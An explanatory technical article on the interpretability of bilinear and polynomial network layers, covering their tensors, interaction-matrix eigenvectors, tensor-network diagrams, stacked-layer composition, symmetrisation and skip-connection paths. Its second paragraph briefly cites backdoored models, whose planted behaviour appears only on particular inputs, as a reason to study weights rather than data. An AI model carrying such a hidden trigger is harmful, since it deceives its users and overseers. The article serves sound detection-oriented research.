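# Tensor-network analysis of stacked bilinear and polynomial layers

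## What are bilinear layers, tensors and tensor networks?

A bilinear layer is a neural network component that computes two linear functions of its input and multiplies the results entry by entry. Most neural networks instead get their nonlinearity by applying a fixed function to each number a layer produces, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each output of a bilinear layer is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, and the weights alone determine its coefficients. The coefficients for all the outputs form a three-dimensional array, called a third-order tensor. Stacking bilinear layers soon makes the array of coefficients far too large to write down, but a tensor network can still represent it exactly as a graph of small tensors.

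Interest in these layers comes largely from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a trained network's internals what computation it performs. Researchers in that field usually run a network on a dataset and study the values it computes internally, but the data can fail to trigger a behaviour. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, give the example of a backdoor, a response planted during training that appears only on particular inputs. Analysing the weights avoids this problem, if researchers can interpret them.

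Bilinear layers are older than this use of them. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) traces early forms to Mnih and Hinton in 2007 and to Dauphin and colleagues in 2016. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit, which multiplies one linear function of the input by a second one that has passed through a nonlinear function. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function. On language modelling it comes close to SwiGLU, the gated layer common in current models. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) found that SwiGLU reached the same loss with 6% fewer passes over the data in a small model, and *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (Riggs, 2026) found the two about equal at 500 million parameters. Deployed models still use the nonlinear function. The survey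 *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) concludes that anyone who wants a bilinear model must train it from scratch, which is a little too strong, because Pearce and colleagues converted an existing model, TinyLlama-1.1B, by gradually making the nonlinear function linear during further training.

### The layer and its tensor

Let the input x be a vector of d numbers. The layer has three weight matrices: L and R, each with r rows and d columns, and D, with K rows and r columns. Its output is

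y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. L and R each turn the input into a list of r numbers, the layer multiplies the two lists together to get r hidden units, and D mixes the hidden units into K outputs. Written out in full, hidden unit h is

(Σ_i L_hi x_i)(Σ_j R_hj x_j) = Σ_ij L_hi R_hj x_i x_j,

and output k adds up the hidden units with weights D_kh, so that

y_k = Σ_ij A_kij x_i x_j, where A_kij = Σ_h D_kh L_hi R_hj.

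The array A is the layer's tensor. A tensor's order is its number of indices, so a vector has order 1, a matrix has order 2, and A has order 3. Each entry A_kij is the weight of the product of inputs i and j in output k.

The layer is called bilinear because, if L and R received different vectors, the output would be linear in each vector while the other stayed fixed. It is nonlinear in x only because both matrices receive the same vector, a step that *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) isolates as a "cloning" operation.

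For a fixed h, the numbers D_kh L_hi R_hj form the outer product of a column of D, a row of L and a row of R. Writing a tensor as a sum of such outer products is called a CP (canonical polyadic) decomposition, so the weights of a trained bilinear layer already give a CP decomposition of its tensor, with one term for each of the r hidden units. The tensor's rank is the smallest number of terms that would suffice, which is at most r but may be lower. A different set of terms may also give the same tensor unless further conditions hold.

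The factored form takes much less space than the full tensor. One language model that Pearce and colleagues studied has layers with 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 hidden units. For each of these layers, L, R and D together contain about 3.1 million numbers, while the full tensor would contain 134 million. However, Dooms and colleagues note that the factored layer is less expressive than an arbitrary tensor of the same shape.

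A layer small enough to do by hand makes all this concrete. Take two inputs and two hidden units, and let D be the identity matrix, so that the outputs are the hidden units themselves:

h1 = (x1 − x2)(x1 + x2)

h2 = (2x1)(x2)

The rows of L are (1, −1) and (2, 0), and the rows of R are (1, 1) and (0, 1). The formula for A gives one matrix of coefficients per output, [[1, 1], [−1, −1]] for h1 and [[0, 2], [0, 0]] for h2, where each inner bracket is a row. Multiplying out the first product gives h1 = x1² − x2², with no x1x2 term, because the first matrix's two coefficients for x1x2, 1 and −1, cancel.

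This redundancy is general. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part, ½(M + Mᵀ), and an antisymmetric part, N = ½(M − Mᵀ). The quantity xᵀNx is a single number and therefore equals its own transpose, xᵀNᵀx, which is −xᵀNx. Only zero equals its own negative. So the antisymmetric part never affects the output, and one may replace A_kij by the average of A_kij and A_kji without changing the polynomial. This step is symmetrisation. In the example it yields

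diag(1, −1) for h1 and [[0, 1], [1, 0]] for h2.

Symmetrisation also makes it possible to tell whether two bilinear layers compute the same thing. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that two layers with equal symmetric parts implement the same quadratic polynomial. The converse also holds, because each polynomial corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor. For example, swapping L and R leaves a layer's outputs unchanged. Less obviously, a layer with hidden units x1·x1 and x2·x2, whose D subtracts the second from the first, reproduces h1 with quite different weights. In both cases, comparing the raw matrices L, R and D would wrongly suggest that the layers compute different things.

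### Interaction matrices and their eigenvectors

Usually one wants to explain some particular combination of a layer's outputs, such as the combination that a digit classifier reads as its score for "3". Let the vector u hold the weights of that combination. The output along u is then

Σ_k u_k y_k = xᵀQx,

where Q is the sum of the symmetrised coefficient matrices, each multiplied by its u_k. This Q is the interaction matrix for the direction u. Its diagonal entries multiply squares of single inputs, and its off-diagonal entries multiply products of two different inputs.

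Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, proposed taking Q apart into its eigenvectors. Since Q is real and symmetric, the spectral theorem supplies perpendicular unit vectors v_1, v_2 and so on, with real eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2 and so on, such that

xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)².

With no cross terms, the output along u is a sum of contributions that each depend only on the input's component along one direction. Such a direction, read as a pattern in the layer's input, is called an eigenfeature. Its sign is arbitrary because the component is squared, so an input that matches the pattern has the same effect as one that matches its negative. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether that effect raises or lowers the output. Keeping only the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value gives the best rank-k approximation to Q.

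For h1 the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1, which is just x1² − x2² again. For h2 they are (1, 1)/√2 with eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1)/√2 with eigenvalue −1, so that

2x1x2 = ½(x1 + x2)² − ½(x1 − x2)².

Two features of this small case also hold in large ones. First, the eigenvectors need not be rows of L or R. The rows behind h1 are (1, −1) and (1, 1), while its eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Second, the eigenvectors depend on the output direction. The sum h1 + h2 has interaction matrix [[1, 1], [1, −1]], with eigenvalues √2 and −√2 and eigenvectors tilted 22.5 degrees from the axes, so no single set of perpendicular directions gives the eigenvectors for h1, h2 and their sum.

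Pearce and colleagues applied the method to a trained one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, using the output direction of each digit in turn. They found that the leading positive eigenvectors resembled pen strokes or whole digits. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg had earlier found that ten eigenvectors per digit were enough to keep accuracy within 1% of the full model's.

Pearce and colleagues ran a harder test using a public interpretability puzzle, in which a classifier had to answer "true" when an image resembled either one particular "1" or its photographic negative. They trained a bilinear model on the task. Its decomposition had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed this similarity. This is better evidence than a row of digit-like pictures because the right answer was known in advance. The team could not apply the method to the puzzle's original network, which was not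 bilinear.

The result for language was more partial. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, they examined a feature that fires on words like "not" and promotes positive words after them. Its interaction matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and an approximation using only those two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true activation. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked the circuit. They also warn that an eigenvector may not correspond to a single concept. Eigenvectors must be perpendicular here, so if a layer uses many overlapping patterns, the eigenvectors will probably be mixtures of those patterns.

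One gap remains in the description. A layer without biases (constants added before the multiplication) has only squares and products in its output, so it cannot tell x from −x. With bias vectors b and c the hidden units become

(Lx + b) ⊙ (Rx + c) = (Lx) ⊙ (Rx) + c ⊙ (Lx) + b ⊙ (Rx) + b ⊙ c,

which has a quadratic, a linear and a constant part. To fit all three into one tensor, put a 1 at the front of the input, so that x becomes (1, x), and make b and c the first columns of L and R. The bias terms then sit in the first row and column of each interaction matrix. If the first factor of h1 had a bias of 1, for example, the unit would compute (x1 − x2 + 1)(x1 + x2) = x1² − x2² + x1 + x2, and its interaction matrix would be [[0, ½, ½], [½, 1, 0], [½, 0, −1]]. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models and saw no harm. The exception was the puzzle above, where the model had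 to learn a threshold and a constant helped greatly.

### Contraction, bonds and diagrams

The formula for A joins three matrices by summing over an index, and every later method does the same on a larger scale. Contraction means joining two tensors by summing over an index they share. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case, where (AB)_ik = Σ_j A_ij B_jk sums over j and leaves i and k free. A sum can also join two indices of one matrix, as in the trace, Σ_i A_ii, which is a single number because no index is left free.

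Formulas with many indices become hard to read, and physicists draw them instead. In the notation that Roger Penrose introduced in 1971, which Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, adapts to neural networks, each tensor is a shape with one line, or leg, per index. A vector has one leg and a matrix two. Joining two legs means summing over the index they share. A matrix product is therefore two shapes in a row with a line between them and a loose leg at each end:

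i — A — j — B — k

In a diagram, the trace of a matrix is one shape whose two legs join in a loop. The number of loose legs is the order of the result, which is two for a matrix product and zero for a trace. Diagrams make some identities easy to see, such as Tr(AB) = Tr(BA), where both sides are the same ring of two shapes read from different starting points.

A drawing of this kind with several tensors is a tensor network. The small tensors are its cores, each line between two cores is a bond, and the number of values its shared index can take is the bond dimension. A tensor with N legs of dimension d has d^N entries, so, as Taylor notes, tensors with many legs usually exist only implicitly, as a network. The order of the sums doesn't affect the result, but it may greatly change the amount of computation needed.

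The diagram of a bilinear layer needs one extra symbol, because the hidden index h appears in three matrices and an ordinary bond joins only two. This symbol stands for a connecting tensor with three legs, equal to 1 where all three indices agree and 0 elsewhere. L, R and D each attach to one of its legs. The legs left free are the two inputs i and j and the output k, so the whole network is a tensor of order 3. Attaching a copy of x to each input leg gives the layer's output.

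Different sets of cores can represent the same tensor. For example, one can insert any invertible matrix G and its inverse at the bond between A and B without changing the product of the two cores, since AB = (AG)(G⁻¹B). Physicists call this gauge freedom. Because of it, the individual numbers in a core can be arbitrary results of training, and an analyst can choose the cores that are easiest to interpret.

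### From one layer to a whole network

A ReLU layer has no such description. ReLU(x1) is zero for every negative x1 but not for positive x1, and a polynomial that is zero on a whole half-line is zero everywhere. ReLU is therefore not a polynomial of any degree, and no fixed tensor reproduces it. One can still stack a gated layer's three matrices into a single array, but this is only a way to store them. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* explains that the index that labels the matrices plays no part in the computation.

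Sharkey, then at the company Conjecture, based his proposal to use bilinear layers for interpretability on this contrast. A ReLU layer multiplies Wx, entry by entry, by a vector with ones for the units that are on and zeros for the rest. The only general way to find that vector is to run the input through the layer, which is the computation we want to explain. In a bilinear layer the corresponding multiplier is Lx, a linear function of the input. If the input is a sum of several features, the output is therefore a sum over pairs of features, and each pair can be studied separately. Adding a third feature adds new terms without changing the existing ones, whereas in a ReLU layer it may switch a unit off and remove what the first two features contributed through that unit.

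In 2021, Elhage and colleagues introduced an influential framework that analyses transformers, the architecture behind current language models, by expanding them into sums of simple paths. It covered only the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and left out the layers that hold about two thirds of the parameters. Sharkey also wrote out the expansion for a one-layer transformer with a bilinear layer, and left deeper transformers to the reader.

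The single-layer method is harder to apply in these deeper cases because it needs a meaningful output direction. The final layer of a classifier has one for each class, but a middle layer has no such ready-made directions. Pearce and colleagues had to get them from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained on activations, which brought back the dependence on data that analysing the weights was supposed to avoid. A large eigenvalue in one layer also doesn't show that the direction matters to the final output, because the next layer may multiply it by something close to zero. Dooms and colleagues therefore treated a whole stack of bilinear layers, whose polynomial doubles in degree with each layer, as one tensor network, and ranked the directions at each bond by their effect on the whole network.

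## What function does a stack of bilinear layers compute?

Take two bilinear layers and feed the outputs of the first into the second. Let B¹ and B² be their tensors, each built from its own L, R and D in the way that A was. Output a of the first layer is

h_a = Σ_i1i2 B¹_a,i1i2 x_i1 x_i2,

and output k of the second is y_k = Σ_ab B²_kab h_a h_b. The factors h_a and h_b each bring their own sum over a pair of inputs, so substituting them gives

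y_k = Σ_i1i2i3i4 C_k,i1i2i3i4 x_i1 x_i2 x_i3 x_i4,

where C_k,i1i2i3i4 = Σ_ab B²_kab B¹_a,i1i2 B¹_b,i3i4.

This is the composition rule. C has one output index and four input indices, so it is an order-5 tensor, and each output is a degree-4 polynomial. B¹ appears twice because the second layer multiplies pairs of first-layer outputs.

The earlier example had h1 = x1² − x2² and h2 = 2x1x2. Add a second layer with the single output

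y = (h1 − h2)(h1 + h2) = h1² − h2² = (x1² − x2²)² − 4x1²x2² = x1⁴ − 6x1²x2² + x2⁴.

The composition rule gives the same answer. The second layer's symmetrised matrix is diag(1, −1), so only two terms of the sum over a and b survive, and C_i1i2i3i4 = B¹_1,i1i2 B¹_1,i3i4 − B¹_2,i1i2 B¹_2,i3i4. With the first pair of indices as rows and the second pair as columns, the sixteen entries are:

| | 11 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
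|---|---|---|---|---|
| **11** | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **12** | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **21** | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **22** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Six entries have two 1s and two 2s among their indices. Each multiplies x1²x2², and they sum to that term's coefficient, −6.

The degree doubles with each added layer. A single layer has degree 2. Suppose every term of every output has degree 2^L after L layers. The next layer sums products of two such outputs, and degrees add when polynomials multiply, so each new term has degree 2^L + 2^L = 2^(L+1). By induction, a stack of L layers has degree 2^L, which is 8 for three layers and 1,024 for ten. Terms may cancel in the sum, but any that remain have this degree.

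When composing layers, the advantage of polynomials over ReLUs is that you can compute the coefficients of the whole stack from those of the layers by adding and multiplying. ReLU layers have no such coefficients to combine. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) cites as an advantage that composing polynomials always gives a polynomial, but this is a weak argument by itself, since composing ReLU layers also always gives a piecewise linear function.

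### The stack as a tree

As a diagram, the composition rule is a binary tree:

```
            y
            |
            B²
          /    \
        B¹      B¹
       /  \    /  \
      x    x  x    x
```

The last layer's core is at the root. Its two input bonds, a and b, lead to two copies of the first layer's core, and every leaf is a copy of the same input. A third layer would put a new core on top of two copies of this tree. L layers unfold into 2^L leaves and 2^L − 1 cores, but only L of the cores are distinct, because all the cores at one level are copies of one layer's core. Dooms and colleagues run the network in the ordinary way, computing each layer once, and unfold it only for analysis.

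A stack of bilinear layers has repeated cores, whereas a general tree tensor network may have a different core at every position. This restriction mostly means that the layers must be wider. If the left and right branches of a two-layer tree need different cores, a single larger first layer can compute the outputs of both, one branch in each half. The second layer then multiplies outputs from the first half only by outputs from the second half.

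As in a single layer, the nonlinearity comes only from feeding in copies of the same input. If the four leaves received different vectors, doubling one of them would double the result, but doubling x doubles all four leaves and so multiplies the result by 16. Equivalently, if all the products x_i1 x_i2 x_i3 x_i4 are collected into one long vector, the output is a linear function of that vector, with C as its weights, and the only nonlinear step is building the vector from copies of x. Dooms and colleagues took the idea of their "cloning" operation from the no-cloning theorem of quantum theory, according to which no linear operation can copy an arbitrary state.

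### Why the lower degrees need a constant

Every term of x1⁴ − 6x1²x2² + x2⁴ has degree 4. A two-layer stack without biases cannot compute x1² or x1 + x2, whatever its weights. A polynomial whose terms all have the same degree n is called homogeneous, and multiplying its input by t multiplies its output by tⁿ. If a three-layer image classifier has no biases, doubling the brightness of the image multiplies every output by 2⁸ = 256.

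Dooms and colleagues think the restriction to high degrees harms generalisation, because real problems often depend on low-degree terms. They therefore include a constant 1 in the input, as for a single layer. Each leaf of the tree can then contribute either the 1 or an input, so a product over four leaves can contain zero to four inputs. For example, the first layer can now compute x1·1 = x1 and 1·1 = 1 as well as x1². The second layer can multiply x1² by x1 to get x1³, or x1 by 1 to get x1 again. A stack of L layers with a constant thus reaches every degree from 0 to 2^L. In the image classifier that Dooms and colleagues trained, products with the constant dominated the first two layers.

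It matters where the constant enters. A bias in the second layer alone could turn the example into

(h1 − h2 + 1)(h1 + h2) = x1⁴ − 6x1²x2² + x2⁴ + x1² + 2x1x2 − x2².

This has terms of degree 2 but none of degree 1 or 3, because h1 and h2 contain only terms of degree 2. Conversely, later layers can use a constant in the input only if the first layer passes it on. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that raise each hidden unit to a fixed power. It proves that such a network with biases in every layer corresponds exactly to one without biases that has one extra unit in its input and in each hidden layer. Each extra hidden unit receives a 1 from the layer below and raises it to a power, which leaves it at 1. A bilinear layer can also pass on the 1 by computing 1·1.

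The scaling behaviour also makes deep stacks hard to train, since activations that are somewhat too large in one layer become far too large a few layers later. The usual fix is to divide each activation vector by its length, but the result is not a polynomial, so the composition rule would no longer apply. Dooms and colleagues instead divided by an average, which is a fixed number after training, and merged that number into a neighbouring weight matrix.

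### One polynomial, one symmetric tensor

Different tensors can give the same polynomial at any depth, as with a single layer. The table above used symmetrised layers. With the example's original weights, the four entries that multiply x1³x2 (C_1112, C_1121, C_1211 and C_2111) are 3, −1, −1 and −1. They add up to zero, so the polynomial has no x1³x2 term.

Symmetrisation removes this ambiguity here too. A tensor is fully symmetric if its entries stay the same under every reordering of its input indices. Averaging any tensor over all the reorderings (24 for four indices) makes it fully symmetric. Comon, Golub and colleagues (2008), in *Symmetric tensors and symmetric tensor rank*, set out the classical result that homogeneous polynomials of degree n correspond one to one with fully symmetric tensors of order n. Usevich and colleagues note that the tensor for a network with several outputs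 need only be symmetric in its input indices, so the reordering excludes the output index.

We get the symmetric tensor from the polynomial by dividing each term's coefficient equally among the entries that multiply that term. A term in x1^p1 x2^p2 … has n!/(p1! p2! …) such entries. In the example, the term −6x1²x2² has 4!/(2! 2!) = 6 entries, so each gets −6/6 = −1. This is the only symmetric choice, because symmetry forces a term's entries to be equal and the coefficient fixes their sum.

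This correspondence is known as polarisation, after a way of recovering the tensor from the polynomial's values alone. For a polynomial p of degree 2 the formula is

S(x, z) = ½(p(x + z) − p(x) − p(z)),

which is linear in x and in z and equals p(x) when z = x. If p(x) = x1x2, for instance, then S(x, z) = ½(x1z2 + x2z1), whose coefficients are the entries of the symmetric matrix [[0, ½], [½, 0]]. For degree n, one expands p(t1u1 + … + tnun) for n vectors u1 to un, takes the coefficient of the product t1t2…tn, and divides it by n!.

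A polynomial with terms of several degrees must first be made homogeneous by multiplying each term by a constant input x0 until it reaches the highest degree. For example, x1² + x2 + 3 becomes x1² + x0x2 + 3x0², which reduces to the original when x0 = 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues apply polarisation to this homogeneous form for networks with biases. Two stacks of the same depth therefore compute the same function exactly when their fully symmetrised tensors are equal.

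### Why symmetrising each layer is not enough

Full symmetrisation is impractical for a deep network. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that it would require writing out the whole tensor, which soon becomes far too large, and that reordering the leaves freely would destroy the tree. They therefore symmetrise each layer separately, which takes little compute and leaves the function unchanged, but does less than full symmetrisation.

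A small function is enough to show the difference. One two-layer network computes x1² and x2² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second. Another computes x1x2 in its first layer and squares it in its second. Both compute x1²x2². After symmetrising each layer, the composition rule gives these entries, with zeros everywhere else:

| | C_1122, C_2211 | C_1212, C_1221, C_2112, C_2121 |
|---|---|---|
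| **(x1²)(x2²)** | ½ each | 0 |
| **(x1x2)²** | 0 | ¼ each |
| **Either network, fully symmetrised** | ⅙ each | ⅙ each |

The first two tensors are never nonzero in the same position, so their inner product is zero. By this measure the two networks are completely unrelated, even though they give the same output for every input.

This is because symmetrising a layer swaps only the two branches below a core. In a two-layer tree, one can swap i1 with i2, i3 with i4, and the first pair with the second. These swaps generate 8 of the 24 possible orders. They cannot produce the order i1, i3, i2, i4, which separates i1 from i2 by moving leaves from one first-layer core to the other. With three layers, the swaps generate only 128 of the 40,320 orders, so the fraction of orders they produce shrinks quickly with depth.

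Two networks with the same tree structure compute the same function if their layerwise symmetrised tensors are equal. They can also compute the same function with quite different tensors, as the two networks for x1²x2² do. So symmetrising each layer, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue allows a principled comparison between such networks, can show that two networks compute the same function but not that they compute different ones.

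One might suspect that the problem comes from choosing a particularly simple function. Usevich and colleagues give an example with two outputs, (x1² + x2²)² and (x1² − x2²)², which they compute with layers that square their hidden units. Such a layer is a bilinear layer with L = R. One network computes x1² and x2², then squares their sum and their difference. The other computes x1² + x2² and 2x1x2, squares both, and gets the second output from the identity

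(x1² − x2²)² = (x1² + x2²)² − (2x1x2)².

Reordering or rescaling the hidden units does not turn one network into the other. This is surprising because the weights of any two neighbouring layers, taken on their own, are unique up to such changes. The two networks' layerwise tensors agree for the first output but are again orthogonal for the second.

The running example happens to avoid the problem. All six entries for x1²x2² in its table are −1, so symmetrising the layers made the whole tensor fully symmetric. With i for the square root of −1, h1 and h2 are the real and imaginary parts of (x1 + ix2)². The second layer computes h1² − h2², the real part of the square of that number, so y is the real part of (x1 + ix2)⁴. Its tensor is symmetric because it is the real part of the outer product of four copies of the vector (1, i), and reordering identical copies changes nothing. This symmetry is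 a property of the network, not of the polynomial, because another two-layer network could compute the same y without it, as (x1² + x2²)² − 2(2x1x2)². That network's layerwise tensor has C_1122 = C_2211 = 1 and −2 for the other four entries, so the six still add up to −6.

### Layers of other degrees

A layer can also multiply more than two linear projections. With r projections, the layer D((L1x) ⊙ (L2x) ⊙ … ⊙ (Lrx)) has a core with r input indices, so each core in the tree has r branches. The degree of a stack is the product of the degrees of its layers, so a layer of degree 3 on top of a bilinear layer gives degree 6. Polarisation holds for every degree, and symmetrising a layer means averaging over all r! orders of its branches. Attention layers also fit this scheme without their softmax, which turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues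 use a version that multiplies two attention scores, each of degree 2 in the sequence of token vectors, and applies the result to a linear function of those vectors, so the layer has degree 5. Adding a bilinear layer on top gives degree 10, and two such blocks give degree 100, not counting the lower-degree terms from skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

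## What do skip connections add to the polynomial?

Most deep networks use skip connections. With one, a bilinear layer turns x into x + B¹(x, x). Here B¹(u, v) is the vector whose entry k is Σ_ij B¹_kij u_i v_j, with B¹ symmetrised so that swapping u and v makes no difference. A second layer of the same kind receives h = x + B¹(x, x) and returns h + B²(h, h). Since B² is linear in each of its two arguments, B²(h, h) multiplies out like an ordinary square:

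h + B²(h, h) = x + B¹(x, x) + B²(x, x) + 2B²(x, B¹(x, x)) + B²(B¹(x, x), B¹(x, x)).

The five terms have degrees 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. A two-layer stack without skip connections or biases has only the degree-4 term. Adding a constant input also allows the lower-degree terms, but the network then has to learn the linear term, whereas skip connections supply x with a coefficient of exactly 1.

Each term corresponds to a path, determined by which layers the signal passes through. For the term x, the signal skips both layers. For B¹(x, x), it passes through the first and skips the second. In the degree-3 term, the second layer multiplies x, which skipped the first layer, by B¹(x, x). Either factor can be the one that skipped the first layer, so the term has a coefficient of 2.

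### How many paths are there?

Suppose the network has T paths after some number of layers. The next layer's skip connection keeps all T, and its bilinear part multiplies every path by every path, which adds T² more, for a total of T + T². This count treats B²(x, B¹(x, x)) and B²(B¹(x, x), x) as separate paths. If we merge such pairs, as symmetrised layers allow, the bilinear part adds only T(T + 1)/2 paths, for a total of T + T(T + 1)/2.

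In a linear network with skip connections, each layer doubles the number of paths. Two layers give (I + W²)(I + W¹) = I + W¹ + W² + W²W¹, with one path for each subset of the layers.

| Layers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear layers** | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| **Bilinear layers, pairs merged** | 2 | 5 | 20 | 230 |
| **Bilinear layers, order counted** | 2 | 6 | 42 | 1,806 |

With skip connections, the number of paths grows much faster in bilinear layers than in linear ones. A bilinear layer multiplies two factors, and each comes through the layers below by its own route, so a path is a branching tree. If the order of the two factors counts, the number of paths roughly squares with each layer. Ten linear layers have 1,024 paths, while ten bilinear layers have more than 10^208.

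However, many of these paths have the same degree. The 20 merged paths of a three-layer network have degrees from 1 to 8, with 1, 3, 3, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 1 paths at each degree, respectively. Paths of the same degree add up to one polynomial, and only that sum affects the output.

### Paths can cancel

The effect is easiest to see with a single number x as the input. Let the first layer compute x + ax², and let the second have coefficient b. The output is

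(x + ax²) + b(x + ax²)² = x + (a + b)x² + 2abx³ + a²bx⁴.

The two paths of degree 2 contribute ax² and bx², which cancel if b = −a. With a = 3 and b = −3, the polynomial is x − 18x³ − 27x⁴, and at x = 0.1 the five paths contribute 0.1, 0.03, −0.03, −0.018 and −0.0027. Ranking the paths by size puts the two degree-2 paths just after x, although together they contribute nothing. Deleting either one would change the output by 0.03, but deleting both would leave it unchanged. A path's effect therefore depends on which other paths are present, not only on its size.

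The same can happen with vectors, completely or only in some directions. If P and Q are the symmetric tensors of two paths with the same degree, then

‖P + Q‖² = ‖P‖² + ‖Q‖² + 2⟨P, Q⟩,

where ‖P‖² is the sum of the squared entries and ⟨P, Q⟩ is the inner product. Cancellation makes the last term negative, so we need the inner products between paths as well as their norms.

These tensors must be fully symmetric for the same reason as in the x1²x2² example. In a three-layer network, one path of degree 4 is B²(B¹(x, x), B¹(x, x)), which multiplies two pairs of inputs. Another is B³(x, B²(x, B¹(x, x))), which multiplies one pair, then brings in the other inputs one at a time. The first could compute (x1²)(x2²) and the second −x1(x1(x2²)). These cancel for every input, but their trees have different shapes, and symmetrising each layer doesn't turn one into the other.

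The importance of a path also depends on the size of the input. Set a = b = 1, so that the polynomial is x + 2x² + 2x³ + x⁴:

| | x | 2x² | 2x³ | x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x = 0.1** | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| **x = 1** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **x = 10** | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

With the same weights, the linear term makes up 82% of the output at x = 0.1, and the degree-4 term makes up 82% at x = 10. So we need some assumption about how large the inputs are before we can call a network "mostly linear" or safely drop its high-degree terms.

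### Treating the skip connection as part of the layer

There is another way to write a layer with a skip connection, which avoids the list of paths. Put a constant 1 at the front of the input, as for biases. The linear term x then becomes the product 1·x, which a bilinear layer can compute. In the one-number example, the first layer has the interaction matrix [[0, ½], [½, a]], because

(1, x) [[0, ½], [½, a]] (1, x)ᵀ = ½x + ½x + ax² = x + ax².

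A second output with the matrix [[1, 0], [0, 0]] computes 1·1 and passes the constant to the next layer. The larger core maps (1, x) to (1, x + ax²), so the layer doesn't need a separate skip connection.

For a vector input, the matrix for output k has ½ in the two positions that pair the constant with x_k, and the entries of B¹_k fill the block for products of inputs. Expressed with L, R and D, a layer with d inputs needs d + 1 more hidden units, one for each product 1·x_i and one for 1·1. A layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 hidden units would grow to 2,561, about a quarter more.

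A stack of these larger layers is again a single tree with 2^L leaves. It still contains all the paths, since each bond carries both the constant and the other values, and contracting the network sums over every combination. The network adds x and ax² before squaring the result, so the paths don't have to be listed, and computation grows with the number of layers rather than the number of paths. Terms from different paths that cancel do so automatically in the sums. However, the combined tensor no longer records which layers a term passed through, which people interpreting the network often want to know.

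A stack without skip connections may also learn to behave somewhat like one that has them. In the first two layers of the classifier by Dooms and colleagues, products with the constant make up about 90% of the cores' norm, so these layers mostly form linear combinations of their inputs.

Skip connections also affect the gauge freedom described earlier, which lets us change the basis at each bond of a plain stack separately. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues note that skip connections carry the input's basis through every layer, which helps to fix the gauge. If we changed the basis after only one layer, the identity matrix that represents the skip connection would become a different matrix. The polynomial would stay the same, but the layer would no longer visibly add its input to its output.

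### A one-layer transformer, term by term

A transformer has skip connections around both its attention layers and the layers between them. Sharkey expanded the simplest case, with one attention layer followed by one bilinear layer. Let e_p be the embedding of the token at position p, meaning the vector that represents it at the start. Each attention head h has attention weights A^h_ps, which set how much it copies from position s to position p, and a matrix M_h (W_OV in Sharkey's notation), which transforms what it copies. After the attention layer, the vector at position p is

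z_p = e_p + Σ_h Σ_s A^h_ps M_h e_s.

The bilinear layer multiplies z_p by itself, so B(z_p, z_p) is the sum of four terms:

- B(e_p, e_p)
- Σ_h Σ_s A^h_ps B(M_h e_s, e_p)
- Σ_h Σ_s A^h_ps B(e_p, M_h e_s)
- Σ_hh' Σ_ss' A^h_ps A^h'_ps' B(M_h e_s, M_h' e_s')

The term B(e_p, e_p) bypasses the attention heads and depends only on the current token. The next two terms pair the current token with a vector that a head has copied. At "good" in "not good", for instance, a head that copies the previous token would let the layer multiply "not" by "good". The copied vector enters through L in one of these terms and through R in the other, so the two terms are equal once we symmetrise B. The last term multiplies two copied vectors, so it may combine two earlier tokens.

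The full output also includes e_p itself and the output of each head, which skip the bilinear layer. A final matrix, the unembedding, turns the total into a score for each possible next token. With H heads, 1 + H paths enter the bilinear layer and, by the same T + T² rule, (1 + H) + (1 + H)² leave it. Eight heads therefore give 90 paths. A second attention layer with eight heads multiplies this by nine to 810, and a second bilinear layer raises it to 656,910.

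Each attention pattern in the last term of the published formula sums over its own source position, as above. Sharkey writes the patterns side by side, as A^h A^h', which could be misread as a matrix product. The final formula also leaves out the unembedding matrix in front of the bilinear terms.

A more serious limitation is that the attention weights here still come from a softmax, so they are not polynomial in the tokens. The expansion is a polynomial only if we hold the attention weights fixed. We can compute the coefficients of a path such as B(M_h e_s, e_p) from the network's parameters, but we need to run an input to find out how strongly the head attends from p to s.

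### Bilinear attention

The bilinear attention of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues has no softmax, which removes this obstacle. With a skip connection and a single head, the layer computes

x_p + Σ_s (x_pᵀ Q1ᵀ K1 x_s)(x_pᵀ Q2ᵀ K2 x_s) V x_s,

where Q1, K1, Q2 and K2 are weight matrices for the scores, V transforms what the head copies, and s runs over the current position and those before it. Each product contains the current token's vector x_p twice and the source token's vector x_s three times, which gives the degree of 5 mentioned earlier. Their model also encodes position by rotating the queries and keys (the vectors Q x and K x) through angles that depend only on the position. This changes the coefficients but not the degree.

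A degree-5 layer multiplies the maximum degree by five, so two of them reach degree 25. Because of the skip connection around the first layer, each factor in the second layer can have degree 1 or 5, and a product of five such factors can have degree 5, 9, 13, 17, 21 or 25. The skip connection around both layers adds a term of degree 1.

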